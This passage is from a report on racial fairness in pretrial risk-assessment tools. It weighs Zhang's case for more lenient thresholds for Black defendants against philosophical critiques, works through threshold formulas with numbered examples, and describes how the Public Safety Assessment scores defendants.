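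Correct predictions can also compound injustice, because a man's children lose him whether or not he would have reoffended. Zhang introduces compounding injustice as an effect of false positives, but the mechanism applies to every detention, which is why the conclusion holds even when the data are unbiased. Zhang imagines a tool that ignores everything biased policing could distort, including postcodes, arrests and convictions, and still gets more than 70% of cases right. Even then, Zhang would lower Black defendants' scores and accept less accuracy, as long as the tool still produced many false positives among them.

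If a court begins with equal error rates and then lowers Black defendants' scores, false positives become more common among white defendants than among Black ones. Under Jorgensen's principle, the white defendants then have a complaint about concentration, and Zhang has to say that compounding outweighs it. That position is defensible, since the white defendants run no greater risk than before, but reducing compounding this way still creates a mild form of concentration.

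### The harm of added crime

Crime can also do more damage where people are already badly off. A burglary may hurt more in a neighbourhood that has had many burglaries and little help from the police. Zhang accepts that false negatives harm Black communities, but thinks the extra harm is unlikely to be disproportionate if both races have the same false negative rate. That view is hard to reconcile with the argument about detention, in which equal rates did not guarantee equal harm.

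Zhang's better answer is that most offences before trial are minor. In Washington, D.C., only 1% of released defendants committed a violent offence before trial. A few more cases of shoplifting would not make residents feel unsafe in their streets, but losing many more neighbours to jail could deprive them of contacts and work. However, the 1% figure covers only people whom courts already release. With an affirmative tool, courts would also release people whose scores are just above the current cut-off, and if the scores are at all accurate, these people will offend more often. Most offences may still be minor, but a court would need figures for the additional defendants it proposes to release.

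In a footnote, Zhang also draws on Shelby to claim that Black Americans arguably have no duty to refrain from offences such as shoplifting, because the system that demands this of them is unjust. The claim does not extend to assault, which remains wrong. The case for leniency is stronger without this claim, because a Black shopkeeper lives under the same unjust system and still bears the loss.

Zhang infers that courts may accept a small rise in crime for the sake of relational equality, because they already give up some safety for other values. Police generally need a warrant to enter a home, most spouses need not testify against each other, and the state may not try someone twice for the same crime. These rules show that safety doesn't always come first, but they protect everyone on the same terms, so they don't support a trade-off that varies by race. That support has to come from the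 claim about unequal damage.

### Hellman and Eidelson on past injustice

Hellman uses "compounding injustice" more narrowly than Zhang, for a wrong that someone does to a particular victim. In Hellman's view, someone compounds an injustice when they make its harm worse and take the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for acting. For example, a life insurer compounds the domestic abuse Amy has suffered if it charges her more because abuse victims are more likely to die young. Eidelson reports from Hellman's earlier work that an entrepreneur who opens near a shop struggling after a robbery compounds the robbery only if the robbery or the resulting trouble is the reason for opening there.

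Most decisions are less direct than the insurer's. Aliyah went to a school that the state had unjustly underfunded, and an employer rejects her because she lacks skills, not because of her school. Hellman still thinks the employer compounds the injustice, because employers choose and weight their criteria knowing that schools are unequal. Machine learning can spread the problem. A lender worried about using income, because job discrimination has lowered Black applicants' pay, might let an algorithm find substitutes such as credit history, health and marital status. Discrimination may have affected all of these too.

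Other reasons can outweigh this reason against acting. Hellman does not think that anyone must stay with an abusive partner because the partner was once abused, although that history carries some weight. In hiring or lending, the principle might help only applicants who fall just short of qualifying. The actor does not need proof that injustice caused the trait in question, since good evidence is enough to give some reason for restraint.

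Hellman's principle would apply in court to a man whose long arrest record is due to unjust policing. If a judge detains him because of that record, the judge compounds the injustice, regardless of how other people are treated. A white defendant might have the same claim, while a Black defendant whose record did not result from injustice would not. The principle would therefore be a poor basis for lowering every Black defendant's score by the same amount, except as a rough estimate of who has suffered which injustice.

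Eidelson doubts that any such distinct wrong exists. Amy is badly off through no fault of her own, which is already a reason not to burden her further. That reason would be just as strong if an illness had shortened her life. There is also something ugly about an insurer treating abuse as one more actuarial variable, as if abuse were acceptable. Eidelson thinks these two concerns account for most of the unease about Amy's case.

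To test this, Eidelson imagines a state that uses a personality test to decide which prisoners to release early. One prisoner does badly because childhood abuse made him more prone to violence. The state would use the same test in a world without child abuse, so it is not exploiting the abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this man what it owes anyone else who is as badly off, as responsible for his situation and as dangerous. Many patterns that algorithms find are of this kind. A criminal record would probably predict reoffending even in a society where nobody had suffered injustice.

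In a reply that Eidelson quotes, Hellman maintains that compounding is wrong whatever it expresses, and suggests that their intuitions may simply "lead in different directions". Eidelson answers that people should also ask whether the principles behind their intuitions are plausible. His argument seems stronger on that test. Suppose a second prisoner is equally dangerous because of a childhood head injury that was nobody's fault. It is hard to see why only the abused man should have a claim to leniency. Hellman is open to extending the principle to misfortune, which would cover both men, but the principle would then be hard to distinguish from a general concern for people who are badly off.

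Lippert-Rasmussen, a philosopher at Aarhus University, makes a similar point. In a manuscript that Eidelson cites, he contrasts Hellman's duty with a simpler duty not to harm people further when they are already unjustly worse off. In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, he finds Hellman's idea appealing but thinks her formulation needs several amendments. In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, which discusses COMPAS, he argues that some of the appeal of Hellman's duty comes illegitimately from a different duty that people confuse with it.

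Eidelson's own explanation focuses on the later effects of disadvantage. When disadvantage follows race, employers and others learn to use race as a sign of ability, and people who expect rejection invest less in their skills, which seems to confirm the stereotype. Segregation makes this worse, for the reasons Anderson gives. Stigma then leads the public to see the result as normal. Eidelson calls this patterned inequality, and would want to reduce it even if it had arisen innocently.

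Zhang's argument is closer to this than to Hellman's, despite the shared phrase. The harm Zhang describes consists mostly of the future effects of detention on defendants and their neighbours, so Eidelson's criticism of Hellman does not undermine most of the argument. But Eidelson's view supports a remedy only if it works. He gives the example of a bank that relaxes its rules to lend to more Black applicants, many of whom then default and lose their homes. If they end up worse off than before, concern about patterned inequality could favour the old rules. Similarly, if many of the extra defendants a court released were soon back in jail on new charges, their neighbourhoods might gain nothing.

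### Whether a prediction can be unfair because of history

Philosophers also disagree about whether past injustice bears on the fairness of the prediction itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Hedden holds that calibration is the only statistical measure that fairness requires, because without it the same score would be stronger evidence about members of one group than about members of another. His example uses people in two rooms, groups with no history. Critics reply that race is not like being in a room, and that what is fair between people in two rooms may not be fair between groups when one has oppressed the other.

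Benjamin Eva also leaves history out. He wants each group's average score to track its actual rate, because he thinks it unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that not everyone shares this intuition. Airports screen every passenger's bags even though some passengers are more likely to be carrying something forbidden, and people regard that as fair.

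Neither view rules out Zhang's conclusion. Lowering a Black defendant's score from 45% to 38% breaks calibration, because 38% no longer means the same thing for both races. Raising the cut-off for Black defendants releases the same man without changing his score. In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) rejects the calibration requirement altogether. He sees no reason why calibration should be necessary for fairness in algorithmic decisions if it is not necessary in other decisions.

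Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, think that history can make a prediction unfair even before anyone acts on it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for others. This is in tension with Zhang, who accepts lower accuracy for Black defendants in order to treat them more leniently. The conflict mostly disappears if the court first makes the best prediction it can for everyone and then applies a more lenient cut-off to Black defendants.

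The encyclopedia also describes an argument by Robert Long that supports different cut-offs without relying on Anderson's theory. Long thinks fairness means giving equal weight to the risk and harm of error for each group. If a needless detention harms one group more, the court should require a higher risk before detaining its members. This is probably the most direct argument for Zhang's conclusion, but it too depends on the claim that detention does more damage in Black communities.

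### Less detention for whom?

Zhang defends affirmative tools only as the fairest kind of risk tool for places that continue to use one. This sets aside the abolition of pretrial detention, but not a tool that is more lenient with everyone. In the opening example, the court could send the Black man home by taking seven points off his score. It could also raise the cut-off from 40% to 47% for all defendants, which would send both him and the white man home. The Black man returns to his neighbourhood either way. If everyone has a claim to basic capabilities, it is hard to see why the first option, which leaves the white man in jail, should be fairer. In the Los Angeles housing case, too, Zhang wants enough homes for everyone rather than a fairer way of rationing them.

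Zhang could reply that releases are limited, because each one adds some risk of crime and Zhang leaves it to local democratic decisions to weigh fairness against safety. If voters will accept only 100 more releases a year, a court has good reason to make them where each does the most good. On Zhang's evidence, that is in neighbourhoods where many people are already in jail, most of which are Black. A weaker reply is that general leniency would still leave more people in jail from Black neighbourhoods than from white ones. It is weaker because Anderson's standard is whether people have enough, and a Black defendant's neighbours gain nothing from the white man's detention.

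With this added premise the conclusion follows, but in a weaker form. An affirmative tool becomes a way of rationing leniency when a court cannot extend it to everyone, and the case for the tool weakens as the limit on releases rises. Zhang accepts that the details depend on each city's incarceration rates and that in some cities the argument may apply to other communities too, so leniency would not always go to the same people.

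## How scores and thresholds are adjusted

Zhang argues for leniency where detention does the most damage, but leaves courts to choose the method and the amount. A designer can change which outcome a tool predicts, the data it learns from, the score, the threshold, or how a court or agency allocates limited places. Changing the outcome or the data mostly corrects mistakes, while changing the score, the threshold or the allocation can favour a group even when every estimate is right.

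### The outcome and the data

Many risk tools predict a new arrest of any kind. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, suggest predicting arrests for violent offences instead, because police seem to record these more evenly across racial groups. The racial make-up of people arrested for violence roughly matches what victims report and offenders admit. This is not true of drug offences, because police are more likely to arrest Black and Hispanic offenders than white ones.

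Predicting a more reliable outcome does not always narrow the gap between groups. In Broward County, police rearrested Black defendants 1.3 times as often as white defendants for offences of any kind, but 1.75 times as often for violent offences (21% against 12%). If a court switched to predicting rearrest for violent offences, its scores would be more trustworthy, but Black defendants could well make up a larger share of those with high scores.

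The records used to make the prediction can also mislead. Suppose two men have sold drugs equally often, but police have arrested the Black man more often. A tool that counts arrests will rate him as the greater risk. If the designer has measured the outcome well, adding race to the model solves this, because the model learns to give past drug arrests less weight for Black defendants. Some courts already make a similar adjustment for sex. Wisconsin, for example, uses separate tools for women and men. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. Group-sensitive adjustment lowers women's scores, but only to the level of their actual risk.

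Adding race to a model may help less. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) found in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that adding race to a model of violent rearrest in Broward County did not improve its predictions. Adding race can even do harm if the outcome data are biased. A model trained on inflated rearrest figures for Black defendants would learn to raise their scores.

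Designers can also collect more representative data. The Ohio Risk Assessment System was built from a sample of only 452 Ohio defendants, yet courts across the country use it.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the designer has done all this and the scores are right. Let $r$ be the chance that a defendant will offend if released, $V$ the harm an offence does and $D$ the harm detention does. Detention does harm $D$ for certain and prevents an expected harm of $rV$. The court should therefore detain when

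$$rV > D, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad r > \frac{D}{V}$$

If an offence does 100 units of harm and a detention does 30, the threshold is 30%. Detaining ten people who each have a 30% risk does 300 units of harm and prevents three offences, which would also have done 300.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues derive the same rule. They also show why a court should use a threshold within each group rather than, say, a lottery. If a court detains one person while releasing someone riskier from the same group, it can swap them and prevent more crime with the same number of people in jail. They assume that detention does equal harm to everyone, though they say that relaxing this assumption would not much affect their formal results. An affirmative algorithm instead uses a higher $D$, and therefore a higher threshold, for a group that detention harms more.

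The simple formula assumes that detaining a man does the same harm whether or not he would have reoffended. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, gives a general version with a separate value for each of the four possible outcomes. Counting only needless detentions as harmful gives a threshold of $D/(D+V)$, which is 23% in this example instead of 30%. Huq (2019), in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, would count every detention as harmful, because even correct ones burden families and neighbours.

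$D$ should also include any crime that detention later causes. If jailing 100 people leads to 15 extra offences after their trials, each detention does a further $0.15V$ of harm, and the threshold rises by 15 percentage points for defendants of every race.

The harm of an offence may also vary between groups. Suppose detention and crime both do a third more harm in poor Black neighbourhoods. Then $D$ is 40, $V$ is 133, and the threshold is still 30%. An affirmative threshold is justified only if disadvantage increases the harm of detention by a larger *proportion* than it increases the harm of crime. Zhang does not compare the two increases. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that too lenient a threshold harms the defendant's own community if most victims of violent crime come from that community.

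### A thousand defendants

Take 1,000 Black defendants whose risk a tool has estimated correctly.

| Risk if released | Defendants | Would reoffend | Would not reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 360 |
| 25% | 300 | 75 | 225 |
| 35% | 200 | 70 | 130 |
| 55% | 100 | 55 | 45 |

Suppose the court uses a threshold of 30% for everyone and then learns that detention does a third more harm in this group. $D$ rises from 30 to 40, and the group's threshold rises from 30% to 40%.

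| | Threshold of 30% | Threshold of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People detained | 300 | 100 |
| False positives | 175 | 45 |
| Offences by released people | 115 | 185 |
| False positive rate | 23% | 6% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 77% |
| Accuracy | 71% | 77% |

The change affects only the 200 people with a 35% risk. Detaining them would prevent 70 offences, or 7,000 units of harm. The detention itself would do 6,000 units of harm at the old value of $D$ and 8,000 at the new one, so it is no longer worthwhile. The court spares 130 people a needless detention but accepts 70 more offences.

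The net gain is only 1,000 units, but the court does not need a precise estimate of $D$. Any value between 35 and 55 leads to the same detentions, so the court needs to know only that detention does at least a sixth more harm in this group. But real scores are spread more evenly than these, so in practice even a small error in $D$ would change the outcome for somebody.

In this example, overall accuracy for Black defendants rises, because false positives fall by 130 while false negatives rise by only 70. Zhang, by contrast, writes that an affirmative tool would lower it. Releasing someone with a 35% risk is the correct decision 65% of the time. Detaining a person is correct with probability $r$ and releasing them is correct with probability $1-r$, so a court makes the fewest mistakes by detaining only people whose risk is above 50%. Raising a threshold therefore improves accuracy up to 50%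 and reduces it after that. If this court raised its threshold to 60%, it would release everyone and its accuracy would fall to 76%.

Zhang's claim therefore holds only where the threshold is close to 50% or above it. It would also hold if accuracy meant how well the score estimates risk, since lowering a score makes it a worse estimate, but Zhang defines accuracy as the share of correct predictions. This measure gives equal weight to a needless detention and a missed offence. A court may have good reason to weigh them differently, so 50% is not necessarily the right threshold.

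### Changing the score instead

The court could leave its threshold at 30% and multiply the scores of these 1,000 defendants by 0.75. The four scores become 7.5%, 19%, 26% and 41%. Only the last is above 30%, so the court detains the same 100 people as before.

The scores are no longer calibrated, however, since 35% of the Black defendants with a score of 26% would reoffend. This matters if anyone uses the score for another purpose, such as deciding who needs supervision after release. Long adds that a judge who knows about the adjustment can undo it by dividing 26% by 0.75 to get the original 35%, and will detain the man anyway if they think that is too high. If the judge does not know about the adjustment, they will follow it, but only because the court has misinformed them about his risk.

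A separate threshold avoids the deception, because the score remains an estimate of risk and the court openly states its judgement about harm. But the tool must then give a recommendation as well as a number, because if judges see only a score from 1 to 10, there is no official threshold to move.

Subtracting ten points would give the same decisions here as multiplying by 0.75, but the two methods differ if the court has several cut-offs. If it also orders supervision for anyone scoring above 15%, multiplying by 0.75 raises the real cut-off for supervision to 20%, while subtracting ten points raises it to 25%. Multiplication is the better choice if every measure the court can impose does a third more harm in this group.

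The same multiplication can also be used purely to correct inaccurate scores. If heavy policing has inflated Black defendants' scores by a third, those who score 35% have an actual risk of about 26%, and multiplying by 0.75 restores calibration. If detention also does more harm to Black defendants, a court would have to adjust for both the inflation and the harm, and would detain Black defendants only if their original score was above 53%.

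Scores can be calibrated even if someone has tampered with them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a decision maker who wants to release all white defendants and so gives each of them the average score for white people, ignoring their records. These scores are calibrated because white defendants reoffend, on average, at the rate the score predicts. A designer could favour Black defendants in the same way. The average risk of the 1,000 defendants above is 24%, so giving each of them a score of 24% would release them all, including the 100 with a 55% risk. The 1,000 defendants would commit 240 offences, compared with 185 under the higher threshold.

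### Estimating the harm of detention

A court needs an estimate of $D$ relative to $V$ to set any of these numbers. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), Stevenson and Mayson avoided putting a price on either by asking people to compare the two directly, such as whether they would rather spend a month in jail or be the victim of a burglary. The median respondent thought that a day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault.

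If a month in jail is as bad as an aggravated assault, $D$ equals $V$, and the threshold for a month's detention to prevent such an assault is 100%. No tool identifies people who are close to that dangerous. Stevenson and Mayson cite a study of COMPAS in which even the highest risk group had a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month. A court that accepted the median answers would release almost everyone, and raising $D$ by another third for Black defendants would make no difference. An affirmative threshold matters only in a court that gives a defendant's liberty much less weight than most people give their own. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that most courts do this.

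The answers hardly varied with the respondent's race, sex or class, so the survey provides no evidence that jail is worse for a Black defendant than for a white one. (According to the magazine Inquest, Bambauer and Roth used the same method to study prison sentences and did find a significant difference between women and men.) If $D$ is higher for Black defendants, the difference probably comes from the effects on families and neighbours, which Stevenson and Mayson left out. They expect indirect harms on both sides and do not think including them would change their main result.

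Cost-benefit analysis can include these effects. *Binary Choice under Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (2020) uses published estimates of the costs and benefits of pretrial detention, and lets the cost of each kind of error vary with the charge, the length of detention and the defendant's group. But such estimates are usually expressed in money. If analysts count lost wages, jailing a well-paid man appears to do more harm than jailing a poor one, the reverse of what Zhang argues.

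Neither approach tests whether one more detention does more harm in a neighbourhood where many people are already in jail. Researchers could test this because chance plays a part in which judge a defendant gets. If similar defendants from the same neighbourhood go before a strict judge and a lenient one, later differences in their families' income or their children's schooling are probably due to detention. Researchers could then check whether those differences are larger where more residents are in jail. Huq observes that current risk tools estimate the benefits of detention without measuring its harms. He calls measuring the wider harms a massive task, but does not accept that as an excuse for avoiding it.

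Huq would raise the threshold for Black defendants only for less serious crimes. For murder or armed robbery, he thinks the wider harms of detention are negligible by comparison, so one threshold should apply to everyone. This does not follow from the formula. Suppose a violent crime does 1,000 units of harm, while detention still does 30 units in one group and 40 in the other. The thresholds are then 3% and 4%. That gap is small, but because few defendants are likely to commit serious violence, many may have a risk between the two thresholds. By definition, the expected harm of releasing a defendant at the threshold equals the harm of detaining him. If a quarter of the harm of detention falls on his neighbours, that share is not negligible, however serious the crime.

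Counting harm to other people also raises a moral difficulty. Long asks whether a court may be more willing to detain irritating people because fewer people will miss them. A father of three would get a higher threshold than a man who lives alone, though both lose the same liberty. One answer is to consider only harm to the defendant, but that removes most of Zhang's case for a racial difference. Another is to use a neighbourhood average, so that the threshold doesn't depend on how popular the defendant is.

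### Race, neighbourhood or disadvantage

A designer also has to decide which defendants get the higher threshold. Zhang uses race, but Huq notes that socioeconomic status might sometimes achieve much the same result. Instead of race, the designer could use the incarceration rate in a defendant's neighbourhood, or an index of disadvantage based on facts such as income, housing and schooling.

Suppose there are 100 Black and 100 white defendants, and 60 of the Black defendants and 10 of the white defendants come from neighbourhoods where many residents are in jail. A race-based rule gives the higher threshold to all 100 Black defendants, including the 40 from neighbourhoods with little incarceration, but not to the 10 white defendants from neighbourhoods with a lot. A neighbourhood rule gives it to exactly the 70 defendants whose detention does the extra damage. Sixty of them are Black, so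 the rule still reduces racial inequality.

| Trigger | Harm it tracks best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Stigma attached to a racial group | Covers people from neighbourhoods with little incarceration |
| Neighbourhood incarceration rate | Damage to families, jobs and local networks | Needs reliable addresses and up-to-date local figures |
| Disadvantage index | Hardship to the defendant | May miss effects on neighbours |

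The best argument for using race concerns stigma. Zhang argues that detaining more Black defendants strengthens the public's association of Blackness with crime, and that other Black people then lose jobs and housing as a result. Detaining a Black man from a prosperous suburb contributes to this as much as detaining any other Black defendant. But stigma is only part of the harm Zhang describes, and probably the hardest part to measure. The neighbourhood rate is clearly a better guide than race to the damage done to families and local networks.

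It also allows a gradual adjustment. Instead of dividing defendants into two groups, a court could let $D$ rise with the number of residents in jail, from 30 in a neighbourhood with very few to 40 in one with many. People on opposite sides of a boundary between similar neighbourhoods would then have only slightly different thresholds. If incarceration fell, the leniency would shrink automatically. The court would still need a rule for homeless defendants and for people who had just moved.

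A disadvantage index would suit a prioritarian such as Arneson, because it measures each person's situation directly. Some of the same facts may also predict reoffending, so a tool could raise both a man's score and his threshold because he has no stable home. This is consistent, since the score estimates his risk and the threshold reflects how much detention would harm him, but a court would have to explain it carefully. Both alternatives to race also have legal advantages in the United States.

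### Levelling up and levelling down

A designer can close a gap between two groups by improving results for the worse-off group or by worsening them for the other. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call these levelling up and levelling down. Suppose a screening tool finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. Levelling down would mean making the tool miss more cancers in the first group until it finds only 70% there too, which would equalise the detection rates but help nobody.

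Most fairness methods minimise the difference between groups while preserving as much overall accuracy as they can. The solution that loses the least accuracy usually improves results somewhat for one group and worsens them somewhat for the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to worsening one group's results when this does nothing to help the worse-off group, and think it can rarely be justified.

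Using data from Broward County, Corbett-Davies and colleagues applied a single threshold that detained 30% of all defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white ones. They then equalised these rates without changing the total number of detentions. Violent crime by released defendants rose by an estimated 7%, and 14% of the people detained were low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released. These low-risk defendants must have been white, because equalising the rates required a stricter threshold for white defendants and a more lenient one for Black defendants.

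Zhang's proposal avoids this because white defendants keep their existing threshold. It reduces detention for some defendants without increasing it for others, though the additional offences harm their victims.

A designer can also equalise error rates by making predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel made the scores for Black defendants less accurate by averaging together people at low and high risk. The false positive rates became equal only when the scores were barely better than guessing. By then, which Black defendants were detained depended almost entirely on chance rather than risk.

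Mittelstadt and colleagues propose levelling up by design through minimum rate constraints, which require a system to reach an acceptable standard for every group. If the screening tool had to find at least 85% of cancers in each group, the designer would have to improve it for the second group and would have no reason to make it worse for the first. Such a minimum resembles Anderson's standard of "enough".

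In court, the equivalent might be a rule that no group's false positive rate may exceed 10%. In the example of 1,000 defendants, a threshold of 30% gives a rate of 23% and breaks the rule, while a threshold of 40% gives 6% and satisfies it. But more arrests could also bring the rate under the limit, making the tool look fairer without reducing the number of people needlessly detained. Suppose the police arrest another 1,000 Black residents for minor drug offences, none of whom would reoffend, and the court releases them all. At the 30% threshold, the court still needlessly detains 175 people, but that is now just under 10% of the 1,760 people who would not reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel use a similar case to show that a false positive rate is a poor measure of a group's well-being. A limit on needless detentions per 1,000 residents would not have this flaw.

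A better tool can sometimes help everyone. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment on an algorithm that supports child protection decisions. The estimates suggest that access to the algorithm reduced harm to Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children, and that it helped disadvantaged groups most. Where better information can help every group, a designer should try it before accepting worse results for one group to improve another's.

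### Sharing out limited places

When places are limited, helping one person means refusing another. For example, a health authority may be able to screen only a fixed share of the population, and Los Angeles has too few homes. Giving a place to someone in a worse-off group is not levelling down in the sense Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise, because that person could not have had it without someone else being refused.

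The kind of limit affects how large the adjustment should be. Suppose a court must fill a fixed number of jail places, and detention does 30 units of harm to each white defendant and 40 to each Black defendant. The court should rank all defendants by $rV-D$, the net harm that detention prevents, and detain those at the top. If $V$ is 100, the two groups' thresholds are always ten points apart, perhaps 35% and 45%. The court should therefore subtract ten points from Black defendants' scores, and for each Black defendant it releases as a result, it must jail a white defendant instead.

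Suppose instead that voters limit how many offences they will tolerate from released defendants. The court should then release the people for whom release prevents the most harm per expected offence, which means ranking them by $D/r$. The thresholds now keep a fixed ratio of three to four, such as 45% and 60%, and the right adjustment is to multiply scores by 0.75. A limit on crime makes more sense for bail than a fixed number of detentions, because courts have no duty to detain a set number of people.

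Designers can apply the same approach outside the courts, to decisions about money. Lima and colleagues cite research on optimising lending programmes to redress past housing discrimination and on estimating the cost of reparations for it. In this work, the designer chooses how to distribute a budget and need not alter anyone's estimated risk.

### Effects over time

All these calculations treat each decision as a single event. But repeated decisions can change the people a tool assesses later, and recent models suggest that a rule that looks fair today may widen gaps over time.

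*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models repeated selection for a resource such as college places. Even when two groups start equal and the selection rule is fair and based on merit, chance can produce a lasting gap. The gap becomes persistent sooner if members of the successful group also help one another, and in the worst case the other group loses all access. Adding college places may help by preventing a small elite from forming. These results support Anderson's concern with segregated networks and suggest that adding places can do more good than changing how a college ranks applicants.

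Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, compare how much a decision maker gives up to achieve fairness immediately and over the long term. Requiring fairness in a single round can mean giving up a lot, even if the groups are nearly identical. Over the long term, simple policies of investing in people can eliminate the gap between groups, and the decision maker gives up little. The model is stylised, and they test it on synthetic and real data. Their findings give a designer a reason to ask whether raising a threshold is the best use of the resources a court is willing to commit.

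People may also respond to the rule itself. In *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (2020), people decide whether to commit a crime partly according to how the courts will treat them, and the planner wants as little crime as possible. The best policy is to require equally strong evidence against individuals in every group, without counting their group's crime rate against them. This deters crime because a person who expects the court to count his group's crime rate against him gains less by obeying the law. Suppose 40% of one group and 20% of another commit crimes, and a person from each group faces evidence that is twice as likely if the person is guilty as if innocent. The chance of guilt is then 57% for the first person and 33% for the second. Treating them alike means tolerating a higher estimated risk in the group with more crime, as an affirmative threshold does. However, the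 model concerns findings of guilt, while a bail decision is a prediction about someone who has not yet been convicted.

The formula implies that a court could swing between high and low detention if it adjusted its bail threshold to the number of people in jail, although nobody in these models does this. Suppose a court raises its threshold to 40% and detains 100 of the 1,000 defendants instead of 300. With more residents at home, another detention might do only 34 units of harm the following year. If the court then lowers its threshold to 34%, it will again detain the 200 people with a 35% risk, which will raise incarceration and the harm of each detention. The court could alternate between 100 and 300 detentions for years. It could avoid this by averaging incarceration rates over several years and changing the threshold in small steps.

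## The example of pretrial risk assessment

So far, this report has described risk tools as producing a percentage, with courts detaining defendants who score above a cut-off. The tools that American judges see are cruder, and some are only loosely connected to detention. Both facts limit what a court could achieve by lowering a score.

### From a record to a recommendation

The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a short scoring sheet. According to the *PSA Research Summary* (2021) from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the initiative that promotes the tool, researchers built it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions and validated it on another 500,000. Its nine factors all come from administrative records and cover the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge is already pending, and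 several facts about earlier convictions, sentences and missed hearings. They do not include race, income, schooling or employment.

APPR's *How the PSA Works* explains that the tool makes three predictions: whether the defendant will miss a hearing, whether police will arrest him again, and whether they will arrest him for a violent offence. Each prediction uses its own selection of factors and its own points. The points for the first two become scores from 1 to 6, where 6 is the worst. The points for violence become a "violence flag", which a defendant either has or does not have.

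Suppose police arrest a 24-year-old man for shoplifting. He has one misdemeanour conviction and another charge pending, and he missed a hearing last year.

| Fact about the defendant | Points for missing a hearing | Points for a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 |
| **Total points** | 4 | 5 |
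| **Score out of 6** | 4 | 4 |

He does not have enough points for a violence flag. Local officials then use a grid to combine the two scores. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, a 4 on both scales puts him at risk level 4 out of 5. A violence flag would have raised him to level 5.

Three of his five new-arrest points come from the pending charge, which nobody has yet proved. Without that charge his new-arrest score would be 2, and the grid would put him at level 2. So if police arrest Black men more readily than white men for the same conduct, Black men will tend to have higher scores, even though the tool does not use race.

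The grid also complicates Zhang's proposal. Suppose the court takes one point off every Black defendant's new-arrest score. The shoplifter's score drops from 4 to 3, which lowers the shoplifter's level from 4 to 3. Another man has the same missed-hearing score but a new-arrest score of 5. His score drops to 4, but he stays at level 4 because the grid gives both scores the same level. He gets no benefit from the adjustment, only because of how the grid is laid out. A court could avoid this by lowering the level instead of the score.

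The levels may have nothing to do with detention. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* advises local officials to attach release conditions to each level, from a simple promise to appear up to regular check-ins or electronic monitoring. It excludes detention because state and federal law determine who is eligible for it, and the matrix applies only after a judge has decided on release. In a court that follows this advice strictly, a lower score would give a Black defendant lighter supervision but would not affect whether he was detained.

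That would make Zhang's adjustment safer but much less useful. APPR reports that studies have not found that pretrial monitoring reduces arrests, except for one that found a benefit only after 180 days. Relaxing supervision would therefore probably cause little crime. But it would not return anyone to their family or job, which is the main benefit Zhang wants.

In practice, however, many judges see the scores before they decide whether to detain, and a high score may influence that decision even if no grid recommends jail. Zhang's argument applies to those judges' courts.

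### How widely courts use the tools

APPR's *Implementing the PSA* lists four states that have adopted the tool statewide (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and 148 counties and cities elsewhere. Nineteen of these places started using it in 2025 or 2026, and thirteen of those are in New Mexico. The list gives start dates but no end dates, so it may include places that have stopped using the tool.

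Courts also use other tools. The Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026) records that all 58 of California's trial courts use a pretrial risk tool to inform release and detention decisions. An older survey, Media Mobilizing Project's *National Tools*, found that around 2020 over 60% of Americans lived in a jurisdiction that used one. It also counted 59 counties using the PSA outside the states that had adopted it statewide. The counts come from two organisations, so they are not strictly comparable, but the PSA has clearly spread.

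Pretrial risk assessment has spread despite organised opposition. In the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, more than a hundred organisations urge courts to release most defendants without using a risk assessment tool. If a court does use one, they say it should never recommend detention. They also suggest exploring "corrective weights" to offset the effects of over-policing and other systemic racism on the data. This is probably the closest campaigners have come to Zhang's proposal, but the weights are meant to correct for biased records, whereas Zhang would lower scores even if the records were unbiased.

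### Convictions and guilty pleas

Courts convict detained defendants more often than released ones. This alone is weak evidence that detention causes convictions, because judges tend to detain people with longer records. In Harris County, Texas, detained misdemeanour defendants averaged 2.1 prior misdemeanours, and released ones averaged 0.9.

Economists avoid this problem by using the fact that chance largely determines which judge sets a defendant's bail. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The strict judge detains 500 and the lenient judge 400, and courts later convict 14 more of the strict judge's defendants. If the judges differ in no other relevant way, those 14 convictions must come from the 100 additional detentions, so detention raised the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points for the 100 people on whom the judges disagree.

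*The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) used this method in Philadelphia and Miami and estimated the difference at 14 points. The sample included over 420,000 defendants, according to *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018), the American Economic Association's summary of the study. Most of the difference came from guilty pleas, which release reduced by 10.8 points.

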